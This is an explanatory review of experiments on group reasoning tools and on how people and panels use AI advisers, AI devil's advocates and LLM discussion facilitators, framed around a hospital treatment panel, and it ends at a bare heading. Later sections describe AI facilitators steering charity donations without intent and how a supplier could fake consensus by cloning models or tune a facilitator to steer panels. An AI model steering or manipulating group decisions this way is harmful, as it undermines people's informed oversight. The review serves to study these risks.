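IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, paid four academic teams to develop better tools for structured group reasoning under a programme called CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation). *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* describes one team's platform, on which groups reason and draft reports together using a technique called Contending Analyses. IARPA also planned an independent comparison of all four systems. According to *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020), the testers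 stopped early, without usable data, because so many of the barely paid volunteers dropped out.

The team behind BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) then ran its own trial. BARD combines a method of calculating probabilities from evidence with a method of organising a group. The first uses a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and a table gives the probability of each effect under each combination of causes. When users enter a new fact, the software updates every other probability.

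*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Sam, a swimmer who takes a drug test. About 1% of swimmers cheat. The test misses 5% of cheats and gives a false positive for 2% of innocent athletes.

| What the panel learns | Probability that Sam cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% |
| The first sample is positive | 32% |
| The second sample is positive | 96% |
| Sam took a permitted medicine that can trigger the test | 49% |

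The medicine could also explain the positive results, so cheating becomes less likely. The network automatically makes this kind of adjustment, which people find hard. But as with the solvers for argument graphs, the answer is only as accurate as the arrows and numbers that people put in.

The group part of BARD comes from the Delphi technique. Members answer alone, see one another's anonymous answers, and then revise their own. A facilitator often collates the answers. Anonymity is meant to stop powerful or dogmatic members from dominating. On short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities, Delphi groups have generally done better than both groups that talk freely and a simple average of the members' first answers.

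BARD applies this sequence to each stage of the work, from choosing the variables to writing the final report. Members cannot see anyone else's work on a stage until they have published their own. After that, they can see the others' contributions without waiting for a facilitator to collate them. This saves time but may allow some of the social pressure that Delphi is supposed to prevent.

In the trial, the researchers randomly assigned 256 participants, 198 to 25 teams that used BARD and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. Over five weeks, both groups worked on three probability problems, and markers scored their reports against a list of correct answers and relevant observations. The teams outscored the individuals by a very large margin, averaging between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations depending on the problem. About half of the participants in each condition dropped out.

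This comparison cannot separate the effects of the software, the training and the group. A team of five or so might have beaten one person without a special procedure, and the trial had no teams that worked with ordinary tools. The BARD researchers think it highly unlikely that such teams would have outperformed theirs, citing an earlier experiment in which individuals working alone used a version of BARD.

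| Experiment | Points scored without BARD | Points scored with BARD |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier experiment | 32% (individuals) | 48% (individuals) |
| Main trial | 17% (individuals) | 41% (teams) |

The earlier experiment is decent evidence that the software and its training help individuals. The researchers also take the larger gap between people with and without BARD in the main trial as a sign that working in groups helps further. But the gap grew because the people without BARD did much worse than those in the earlier experiment, and the BARD teams scored lower than the solo users had. The two sets of scores are hard to compare because participants in the earlier experiment worked in a laboratory and could earn bonuses for good answers.

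The problems also favoured BARD, because the researchers chose ones ideally suited to Bayesian networks and supplied all the necessary probabilities. A treatment panel would have to estimate many of the probabilities itself, and the trial did not test whether BARD helps with that.

In *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*, Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues studied the exchange of answers in isolation. Participants drew their own causal diagrams for two problems, then saw six others for each, rated them and could revise their own. The revised diagrams were better than the originals, and the diagrams rated highest were better still. Rating also seemed quicker and easier than revising. Participants believed the six diagrams came from their own group, but the researchers had selected them in advance, so a real group might have had worse diagrams to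 choose from.

Stromer-Galley and colleagues, another CREATE team, studied how rigid the structure should be. They compared people who reasoned unaided, people who followed a fixed sequence of steps, and people who used the team's own tool, TRACE, which let them choose how to work. The TRACE users produced the best reasoning. The fixed sequence left out ACH's matrix and counted supporting evidence, so the study did not test ACH itself. The result is still evidence against protocols that force every discussion through the same stages, and for ones that let participants move back and forth, as the eight-stage deliberation model does.

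### Assigned critics and genuine dissenters

BARD lets members compare answers but does not ensure that they disagree. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared three ways of handling disagreement in groups of business students. In dialectical inquiry, half of the group recommended a plan and the other half built a rival plan on opposite assumptions. In devil's advocacy, the other half only criticised the first half's plan. The remaining groups talked until they reached a consensus.

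Both forms of organised conflict produced better recommendations than consensus, and dialectical inquiry was best at bringing out sound assumptions. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more willing to work together again. A hospital that chose a protocol by staff satisfaction might therefore pick the one that exposed the fewest errors.

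Later experiments tested whether critics need to believe their own objections. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared groups that included a genuine dissenter with groups in which someone had been told to play devil's advocate. The genuine dissenter prompted more and better solutions, even when the others knew that the devil's advocate personally agreed with the assigned position. People may take an objection less seriously once they know it is part of a role.

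Groups usually prefer to read information that supports the option they already favour. In a study of 201 employees and managers in groups of three, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that initial disagreement among members reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did. In later work with hidden-profile tasks, where each member holds different pieces of the relevant information, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that initial disagreement improved decisions even when nobody started with the right answer.

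These findings are compatible. An assigned critic seems better than none, and a genuine dissenter seems better than an assigned critic. Any AI devil's advocate is an assigned critic. A hospital cannot order its clinicians to genuinely disagree, but it can avoid suppressing any real disagreement. If the three clinicians write down their answers privately, the chair can see whether they differ and ask the dissenter to speak first. The chair would need to appoint a devil's advocate only if all three agreed.

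### Why the panel should talk before it averages

Independent answers, real disagreement and averaging each have some experimental support, but the order in which a panel uses them matters. Suppose the clinicians privately estimate the risk that drug X will harm the patient. The two physicians say 10% and 15%, and the pharmacist, who has seen the kidney test, says 95%. The average is 40%, so a panel that rejects drugs only when the risk exceeds 50% would still prescribe X. Averaging gives the pharmacist's estimate the same weight as the others, although she has information that the physicians lack.

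If she explains her estimate first, the physicians can check the test result and revise theirs. If both raise their estimates to 90%, the average becomes about 92%. This is the Delphi sequence, in which participants exchange reasons as well as numbers. Full anonymity could hinder this, because the physicians might dismiss an unexplained 95% as a mistake. The panel could keep names off the first answers but require everyone to attach the evidence behind their estimate, so that the physicians see the kidney result whether or not they know who found it.

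## Experiments on people and groups who receive AI advice

An AI adviser gives every member of a group the same suggestion. If the suggestion is wrong, discussion could help the members notice the mistake or lead them to agree on it. The most useful experiments report separately how often people followed correct advice and wrong advice. Others measure only how people felt about the discussion, but people can feel better about a discussion while deciding less accurately, or the reverse.

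### Groups and individuals with the same adviser

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked 326 online workers in the United States to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants read eight facts about each defendant, such as age and number of earlier offences, along with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used. Ninety-three participants worked alone, and the others formed 92 groups, which talked in a chat room until all members chose the same answer. Everyone first did eight practice cases and learned the correct answer to each, so they could see how often the program was wrong. They then judged six more cases without feedback.

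| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 63% | 76% |
| Followed wrong advice | 53% | 68% |
| Made correct decisions | 55% | 58% |

Groups followed the program more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and both differences were statistically significant. The share of correct decisions did not differ significantly between groups and individuals. Individuals were 10 percentage points more likely to follow correct advice than wrong advice, compared with 8 points for groups. Neither were good at telling correct advice from wrong advice, and group discussion did not make them better at it.

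The program was right in only 57% of the cases the researchers prepared, so agreeing with it more often improved the groups' accuracy only a little. If it had been right in 80% of cases, the same rates of agreement would have made individuals about 60% accurate and groups about 67%, and the groups' over-reliance would have looked like an improvement.

In the chat logs, many groups began by saying whether they agreed with the program, so its prediction became the starting point for the discussion. Others used it to break a deadlock, with messages such as "should we go with the machine?" Chiang and colleagues later suggested that some members anchor on the AI's recommendation, while others follow the majority or want to avoid conflict.

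The procedure probably contributed too. Participants saw the prediction before forming their own view. Groups also had to be unanimous, so they needed a tiebreaker, which individuals did not. Dropouts had left 43 of the 92 groups with only two members, so there was no majority to follow when they disagreed. The experiment therefore shows that groups relied more on the AI under these rules, but not that they would under every rule.

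Groups did have some advantages. Individuals were 14 points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while the gap for groups was about 2 points. Groups were also more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled the program. Groups relied less on the program when their members differed more in how race and charge severity affected their predictions, but these groups were no more accurate.

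### An AI that argues against the AI

A hospital could try to counter this tendency by adding a second AI as devil's advocate. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on the same kind of task with 350 people in 120 groups. This time, each member made a private prediction before seeing the AI's, and the group's decision was the final answer that most members gave.

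The researchers gave the adviser a known weakness by leaving Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier offences out of its training data. It was right in 66% of test cases overall, but in only 48% of those involving these unfamiliar defendants. The eight cases that each group judged came from a harder pool, in which the adviser was right about 37.5% of the unfamiliar defendants and 62.5% of the others. On unfamiliar cases, a group would therefore have done better by choosing the opposite of what the adviser recommended.

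The devil's advocate ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, and came in four versions. It argued against either the AI's prediction or the group's initial majority. In the non-interactive versions, it posted three critical remarks of fewer than 20 words each and then fell silent. In the interactive versions, it processed every message in three steps:

1. Decide whether the message analyses the case, asks a question or does neither, and respond only to analysis.
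2. Decide whether the writer agrees with the position that the advocate has to oppose.
3. If so, challenge the writer's reasoning in one or two sentences.

Only the interactive advocate that opposed the AI made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which is probably no more than seven percentage points, since a yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of at most about 0.5. The two advocates that opposed the majority had no significant effect, but one of them took part in only 17 groups, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

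Chiang and colleagues conclude that the successful version promoted appropriate reliance, but the evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers compared four advocates with the control group on three outcomes, and twelve independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance almost half the time. None of the advocates significantly reduced the groups' reliance on wrong advice.

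The improvement also came mainly from defendants of the kind that the adviser had trained on, and it was only marginally significant when these cases were analyzed alone (p = 0.069). On unfamiliar cases, where the adviser was usually wrong and groups most needed help, the interactive advocate had no reliable effect. Oddly, on these unfamiliar cases, groups seemed to follow correct advice more often after reading criticisms from the non-interactive advocate that opposed the AI, though this result was also marginal.

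A likely reason is that the advocate had no information that the group lacked. It received the defendant's details and the AI's prediction, but nothing about the training data. One non-interactive advocate did raise the right question, whether the adviser was biased against Black defendants, but nobody in the group could answer it because the practice cases had included only Black defendants with many earlier offences. An AI critic's question about whether drug X is safe for this patient would likewise help the treatment panel only if somebody could look up the kidney test.

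Members of the groups that the advocate helped most rated their own performance at 4.1 on a five-point scale, the lowest of any condition. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8, compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate. They also wrote considerably more. The researchers suspect that the constant argument made members uncomfortable even as it improved their decisions. The same pattern appeared in the 1986 experiment on organised conflict among business students.

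Some participants complained that the advocate repeated itself, asked about facts that were not in the file, and sometimes replied after the conversation had moved on. One wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." Newer models would probably avoid many of these technical faults, so the result is a poor guide to what an AI critic can do now. But under the same design, a better model would still oppose the adviser even when the adviser is right. If it were also more persuasive, it could talk groups out of correct advice as well as wrong advice.

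### Showing more of the advice

Designers can show people more of the basis for a recommendation instead of adding a critic. In their used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues tested four displays with 60 participants each. All participants saw the AI's overall verdict on whether a price was reasonable. One group saw only that verdict, a second also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, a third also saw a written explanation, and the fourth saw everything. GPT-5.1 gave the advice, and three car experts had determined the right answers.

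| Display | Correct decisions | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% |
| Everything | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% |

People who saw everything made more correct decisions because they agreed more often with the AI, which was right 75% of the time. They also caught fewer of its mistakes, although the differences among the four displays in how people handled wrong advice were not statistically significant. All four groups scored well below the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI.

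The overrides show that participants could tell little from the display about whether the AI's advice was correct. They rejected the advice in 30.5% of all trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about 68% of their overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. If they had chosen at random which advice to reject, the figure would have been 75%.

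Showing the separate verdicts raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%. Written explanations had a similar benefit and did not measurably reduce the share of wrong advice that people overrode. Explanations therefore seem the safer addition, but neither addition helped people tell good advice from bad. A protocol that makes an AI state its reasons still needs a step that leads someone to check a fact or raise an objection.

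### Discussing disagreements one point at a time

In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested a system that comes closer to an argumentation protocol. Participants estimated an applicant's chance of admission to a graduate programme. They first stated how much each attribute, such as grades or recommendation letters, raised or lowered that chance. The AI then showed its figures, and the interface flagged attributes where the two differed by at least 15 points. Participants could discuss any attribute with the AI, and both sides could revise their figures. A language model conducted the conversation, and a separate statistical model supplied the predictions and evidence.

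The AI revised its opinion of an attribute with a formula:

New opinion = [(1 − U) × A + S × H] / (1 − U + S)

Here A is the AI's current opinion, H is the participant's, U is the AI's uncertainty from 0 to 1, and S is the strength that the system assigns to the participant's argument. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades raise the chance of admission by 20 points, and the participant thinks they lower it by 10. If U is 0.4 and S is 0.6, the AI's opinion moves to (12 − 6) / 1.2 = +5. If U is 0.1, it moves only to +8.

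This makes the advice contestable, but only in a limited way. The new opinion always lies between the two old ones, so the exchange cannot move the AI outside that range. A confident AI changes its opinion least, even when it is wrong. The formula also suits matters of degree better than decisive facts. If the pharmacist proved that the patient could not clear drug X, the panel would want the AI to withdraw its recommendation, and a compromise would be dangerous.

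The experiment had 153 participants, all of whom had at some point been admitted to a US graduate programme. One group discussed the cases with this system. Another made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction with an ordinary explanation of how much each attribute had contributed to it, and then decided. A third worked without AI. The researchers chose four cases that people found hard and on which the AI was right only half the time.

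| | Ordinary explanation | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 52% | 60% |
| Followed wrong advice | 65% | 47% |
| Rejected correct advice | 29% | 32% |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

Discussion significantly reduced over-reliance without a significant rise in under-reliance. Unlike the richer displays, it seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad. The next table shows this as the share of correct advice that people followed minus the share of wrong advice they followed. The tasks differ, so rows are comparable only within the same task.

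| Task and condition | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, individuals | 63% | 53% | 10 |
| Reoffending, groups | 76% | 68% | 8 |
| Car prices, overall verdict only | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| Car prices, everything | 77% | 65% | 13 |
| Admissions, ordinary explanation | 71% | 65% | 6 |
| Admissions, discussion | 68% | 47% | 21 |

The admissions experiment is the best evidence here that exchanging arguments with an AI can improve oversight, but people who discussed the cases were not significantly more accurate than people who had no AI. The discussion may mainly have prevented the harm an unreliable adviser would otherwise have done.

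It is also hard to say which part of the procedure worked. Before seeing the advice, both groups with AI made a prediction, but only the discussion group also had to break its judgement down by attribute. That step alone may have made people think harder or hold on to their own view. The typical participant in the discussion group moved less than a tenth of the way towards the AI's estimate, compared with about half the way in the explanation group. With an AI that is right half the time, ignoring it does no harm on average. Ma and colleagues say that the benefits may not carry over to a more accurate AI.

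The conversations suggest that some people found real faults. The statistical model favoured applicants from the United States over those from Asia, and 15 of the 48 participants in the discussion group noticed. One asked why an applicant's Asian origin counted as a negative. Contestability is meant to allow this kind of challenge, and participants could make it because the AI had given a separate figure for each attribute.

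Satisfaction again did not correspond to accuracy. The discussion group trusted the AI less than the explanation group did (4.5 versus 5.5 on a seven-point scale), which was reasonable because the AI was wrong half the time. The discussion group was also less satisfied than the group without AI. People who received ordinary explanations were more confident in their decisions than people without AI, but no more accurate.

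Discussion with the AI took almost four minutes per decision, about seven times as long as reading an explanation. A treatment panel could spend that long on a difficult case but not on every prescription. Each participant talked to the AI alone, so it is still unknown whether discussion would work for a panel.

### Panels of several AIs

A hospital might also ask several AIs for advice, hoping they would expose one another's mistakes. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs. Participants made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their partner again. They answered, read each AI's prediction and explanation in turn, and answered again. The AIs were simple statistical models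 called decision trees, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

Three AIs were better than one on the income question, where accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and on the dating question, where median accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. The difference on the reoffending question was not significant. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any question.

Agreement among the AIs had a stronger effect than their number. The table shows how often participants in the five-AI condition switched to the majority's answer after initially disagreeing with it.

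| Split among the five AIs | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Following a unanimous panel usually made sense, because these AIs were more accurate when they all agreed. But it also led people to abandon correct answers when the whole panel was wrong. On the income question with three AIs, participants who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs gave the wrong answer, compared with 60% when one of the three agreed with them.

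Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views because a single dissenting AI can reduce the pressure to conform. In the five-AI condition, one dissenter significantly reduced switching in the reoffending and dating tasks, but not in the income task. Less conformity did not always mean better judgement. In the reoffending task, participants who initially disagreed with the majority gave a correct final answer in 67% of cases after unanimous advice, but in only 37% after a four-to-one split. After the split, they accepted correct advice much less often and were no better at keeping a right answer against a wrong majority.

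Part of this may reflect the cases themselves, because the researchers did not decide when an AI would dissent, and models tend to disagree about cases that are harder to predict. After a three-to-two split, people were about as accurate as before any advice, and less confident on the income and reoffending questions.

A unanimous panel deserves more weight when its members' errors are independent. Suppose three such AIs are each right 70% of the time. All three will be right in 34.3% of cases and all three wrong in 2.7%, so a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. If the three are instead copies of one model that always give the same answer, they will be unanimous in every case but right in only 70%. The clinicians would see the same display either way. In the used-car experiment, people gave weight to agreement even though it carried no information about whether the advice was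 correct.

This makes the procedure easy to manipulate. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone can copy AIs to create an artificial majority. A supplier that wanted a hospital to accept its recommendations could add two more versions of its own model and present the result as a consensus. The hospital should therefore ask what data and models the advisers share, and how often they have made the same mistake. Making the AIs seem more human, with faces, names and a conversational tone, did not significantly change accuracy or reliance among another 88 participants.

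### Helping a junior member to dissent

None of these methods helps a junior physician who sees the problem but is afraid to contradict a senior colleague. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 48 people in South Korea, in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received part of the promised payment, although everyone was paid the same in the end. The groups chose an employee to promote or a company to work with, and the researchers gave the junior different background information than the seniors so that the junior would tend to disagree with them. Each group held one discussion without AI and another in which GPT-4o posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

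On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.1 to 5.6 when the AI took part, and satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.3 to 5.9. Juniors gained the most. Their psychological safety (how safe they felt speaking up) went from 3.7 to 4.1, but the change was not statistically significant and left them far below the seniors, at 6.2.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 96 people in 24 groups, again with three seniors and one junior in each. In one condition, the AI posted only its own counterarguments. In the other, the junior could also send the AI a private message, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. Because the AI also kept producing its own objections, the seniors could not tell which ones came from the junior.

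The AI's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and participants more satisfied. The private channel increased juniors' participation, but they felt less safe and less satisfied, although the researchers had expected stronger anonymity to have the opposite effect. Lee and colleagues warn that rewording people's dissent can obscure it or lead others to discount it.

Neither experiment shows whether the decisions improved. Both examined feelings, and the tasks in the 2025 experiment offered a choice between stable, ambitious and compromise options with no correct answer. In the earlier reoffending task, the AI critic seemed to improve accuracy but left people less pleased with their teams. This contrast is a reason for caution, since a critic that everyone likes may change few minds.

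On the treatment panel, hiding the source of an objection would also remove information. If the junior physician had seen the kidney result and the AI presented the concern as its own, the others might dismiss it as another routine counterargument. The record would attribute the objection to the AI, and nobody would know whom to ask about the test. A private channel would be more useful if it passed on the evidence and said that a panel member had supplied it, even without giving the name. Anonymity is limited in a panel of three, so the hospital would still need to protect junior staff who speak up.

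## Experiments with an AI as discussion facilitator

An AI can influence a group by facilitating its discussion, without advising it or arguing with it. A facilitator has no vote but manages the discussion, for example by summarising what people have said or inviting a quiet member to speak. On the treatment panel, asking the pharmacist for her view before the vote might be enough to bring up the kidney test. However, a facilitator that summarises a discussion also chooses which points to repeat.

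Recent experiments have had mixed results on whether AI facilitators improve decisions. None of the experiments below included a separate AI adviser, so they show how well facilitation helps people pool what they know. They give only indirect evidence on whether it would help people catch wrong advice.

### The hidden-profile task

Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden-profile task in 1985. In this task, the group as a whole has enough facts to tell which option is best, but no single member does. Groups usually do badly at it. They tend to repeat what everybody already knows and to bring up facts that support their first impressions. Researchers have also used the task to study dissent.

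In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to hire one of three professors. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as teaching or funding, each rated average, good or exceptional. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Everyone could see the ratings for four attributes, and each member could see two more that the others could not. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each member could see.

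| Facts available to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C | Best on these facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | C |
| The whole group | 4 | 3 | 3 | A |

Member 1 starts with the right candidate but cannot know that the choice is right. The other two can identify the right candidate only if the group pools its private facts.

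### A facilitator that steps in when needed

Córdova and colleagues randomly assigned 138 groups to one of three conditions. Some groups had no facilitator, some had one that wrote to the whole group, and in the rest each member had a facilitator that wrote to them privately. The groups talked by text for at least five minutes, and then each member voted separately. Each member earned a $1.50 bonus if all three chose the best candidate.

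The facilitator could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate against an emerging consensus (the devil's advocates that Chiang and colleagues had tested earlier could also oppose an AI's advice). It worked in three steps:

1. After a new message, GPT-5 scored each of the three interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment.
2. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote the message.
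3. If somebody had posted in the meantime, the system discarded the message and started again from the latest conversation.

Summaries scored higher when people were discussing several attributes at once or asking what they had covered. Prompts scored higher when a member had said nothing for eight to ten lines, and the devil's advocate scored higher when people agreed quickly without considering alternatives. All three scored lower if the facilitator had recently made the same kind of intervention.

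The facilitator had no access to the candidates' ratings until participants mentioned them, so it could not identify the best candidate. But its instructions listed the attributes each member could see. The public version could therefore detect, for example, that nobody had yet mentioned funding and that member 2 was the person to ask. A hospital's facilitator would seldom have such a complete list of what each person knows.

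| | No facilitator | Private messages | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that unanimously chose A | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Private facts about A disclosed, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Groups that were unanimous, right or wrong | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Groups that were unanimously wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |

The first row shows a large and statistically significant improvement. The last two rows follow from the odds ratios for consensus that Córdova and colleagues report. Without a facilitator, 65% of unanimous groups were right, compared with 70% with a facilitator using private messages and 68% with one using public messages. Unanimous answers were therefore hardly more reliable with a facilitator, and most of the improvement came from more groups reaching unanimity.

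Most of that extra agreement was still on the right candidate. Private facilitation produced 14 more unanimous groups than no facilitation, with 11 more choosing correctly and three more choosing wrongly. But the design favoured this outcome, because each member began with a different favourite and so no wrong candidate started with an advantage. The scoring may also exaggerate the benefit. In some of the split groups without a facilitator, two of the three members probably voted for A, so a majority vote would have been correct.

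Sharing more facts does not explain all of the improvement either. In 15 groups without a facilitator, 19 with public messages and only 12 with private messages, all three members had seen enough by the end of the discussion to identify A. Yet the groups with private messages chose A as often as those with public ones. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages may have helped people take seriously facts that went against their first choice, but they did not test this. Nearly all participants in facilitated groups saw a summary and most saw a devil's-advocate message, so the experiment can't show which intervention helped.

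### Private or public messages

Accuracy was the same with private and public messages. Public facilitation significantly increased the number of private facts about A that members disclosed, while private facilitation did not. Private facilitation cut the repetition of public facts by about half, after adjusting for discussion length and the number of attributes covered. The reduction with public messages was 38% and just missed statistical significance. The two forms of facilitation did not differ significantly from each other on either measure.

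Participants preferred the public facilitator. They rated it significantly higher on seven of eight usability questions, and the difference was largest for the feeling of collaborating with it. Some members who received private messages disliked that their teammates were reading something else.

Their complaint matters more for oversight than the ratings do. The private devil's advocate was instructed to argue from the attributes each member could see, so three people might read three different arguments. A manipulator could use the same feature to tell each clinician whatever was most likely to persuade them, and nobody would see all the messages. Since private messages did not improve accuracy, the treatment panel would do better with public messages that appear in its record.

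### When everyone starts with the same wrong answer

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, set a harder task. Groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. The researchers scored the cities on 30 facts, adding a point for each positive fact and subtracting one for each negative fact. Eldoron was the best city with six points, and Myloria had two. But the facts each member received gave Myloria three points and Eldoron only one or two, so all five began with a reason to prefer the same wrong city.

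The experiment compared four conditions across 281 groups. One had no facilitator, and one had only an opening message that encouraged people to share what they knew. In another, a sixth participant acted as facilitator. In the last, GPT-4o was the facilitator and wrote every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it. The human and AI facilitators had the same core instructions, which were to make sure that everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons. Neither had information about the cities.

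| | No facilitator | Opening message | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra facts mentioned, compared with no facilitator | – | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Groups in which every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose shared facts favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

The AI drew out significantly more facts than any of the alternatives. The gain seems to have come partly from people who would otherwise have contributed nothing. However, the differences in the final row are not significant, so there is no sign that the extra facts led to better decisions. A small benefit is still possible, since a 95% confidence interval calculated from the shares for AI and no facilitator runs from a loss of about 23 percentage points to a gain of about six. Even a six-point gain would be far below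 the 24-point gain that Córdova and colleagues found.

In the AI condition, the facts that people mentioned favoured Eldoron, the right answer, in 63% of groups, but only 23% chose it. In a statistical model, a point in favour of Myloria influenced the choice between the two cities almost twice as much as a point in favour of Eldoron. Alsobay and colleagues think that people may have kept interpreting new facts in light of their first impression.

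Agreement within a group did not mean it had decided well. In 254 of the 281 groups, all members reported the same decision, yet roughly three-quarters of all groups had chosen the wrong city. Of these experiments, this one most resembles a panel that has received wrong AI advice, since the advice would give all three clinicians the same mistaken starting point. A facilitator might get the pharmacist to mention the kidney test and then list it as one drawback beside several advantages of X. The comparison is limited because most of the facts about the cities were minor, whereas proof that a patient cannot clear a drug should rule that drug out.

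The human facilitators were participants with no training in the role, so the experiment does not show that AI outperforms a professional. They wrote nine messages on average, each about nine words long, while the AI wrote seven of about 79 words each. The AI addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the humans, which may be why more people contributed. Participants thought the AI was better at drawing out and summarising information but also more distracting, and some felt it had singled them out.

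### Steering without a right answer

Many group decisions have no correct answer that could be used to check a facilitator's influence. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied one such decision with 879 participants and $7,200 of real donations. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities. Each group did this three times, with different charities and a different condition each time.

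The first experiment compared three AI models as facilitators but included no unfacilitated discussions. The second had 675 participants and compared two styles of facilitation with unfacilitated discussion. The "summarization" facilitator mainly restated people's views. The "principles" facilitator looked for common problems, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and responded to them. Both facilitators used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

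Each member gave a preferred split before and after the discussion, and the researchers scored the group's consensus from 0 to 100 by how similar the three splits were. Discussion raised the average score by 29 points without a facilitator, 32 with the summarization facilitator and 26 with the principles facilitator. The differences were not significant. The facilitators also had little room to improve the score, because more than half of the unfacilitated discussions ended with the maximum score.

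Agreement did not change, but the donations did. Steering is a measurable shift that a facilitator causes in a group's decision, intentionally or not. To measure it, Parisi and colleagues subtracted each charity's average share after unfacilitated discussions from its average share after facilitated ones. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the principles facilitator and 3.8 points less with the summarization facilitator. The researchers shuffled the charities, so each one should have faced similar competition in every condition.

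These results are exploratory, because the researchers chose the size of the experiment to detect changes in consensus and looked for steering afterwards. Nine charities and two facilitators give 18 comparisons, of which about one would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The reported p-value for the Global Fund for Women is below 0.001, which remains significant after correcting for 18 tests, but the comparison should be repeated in an experiment designed for it. Gemini also seemed to raise donations to an animal charity in the first experiment, but this evidence is weaker because the unfacilitated groups used for comparison came from the second experiment.

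The transcripts suggest how steering might happen. Facilitators often repeated the splits that participants proposed, which can turn one person's unusual suggestion into the starting point for everyone. In one conversation from the first experiment, a participant wanted to give 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans. Another preferred 50% for each animal charity and nothing for the orphans, but offered to change. The first participant then said 50% each would be fine too. Gemini asked the group three times whether they were comfortable with that split, until everyone had agreed. In another conversation, GPT-5 mini opened with three splits of its own, and the first participant to answer picked one.

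Repeating unusual proposals would make donations more variable. It would lower a charity's average only if most of the repeated proposals were low, so repetition does not fully explain the results.

### Whether steering needs intent

Nobody appears to have intended the Global Fund for Women to lose money, and the summarization facilitator had instructions to stay neutral and not to suggest any amounts. The charity still lost money, so a hospital cannot rule out steering just because the facilitator's instructions look neutral or because it trusts the supplier's motives.

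Human facilitators also steer discussions. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* reports an experiment in a real deliberative process, in which moderators who expressed their own views, even in a limited way, significantly changed participants' attitudes and behaviour. An AI differs mainly in scale, since one supplier's model could facilitate thousands of meetings and push them all in the same direction.

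A manipulator could also exploit unintended steering. A drug company could test 50 versions of a facilitator and offer hospitals the version with which panels most often chose its product. Every message might look fair, and the minutes would contain nothing as easy to challenge as a suspicious order of votes.

A shift in what groups decide is not always harmful, though. In the hiring task, the facilitator moved groups towards the best candidate. With charities, nobody can say whether the new split was better or worse. The objection is that the groups had not agreed to this influence and could not see it.

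### Feeling included

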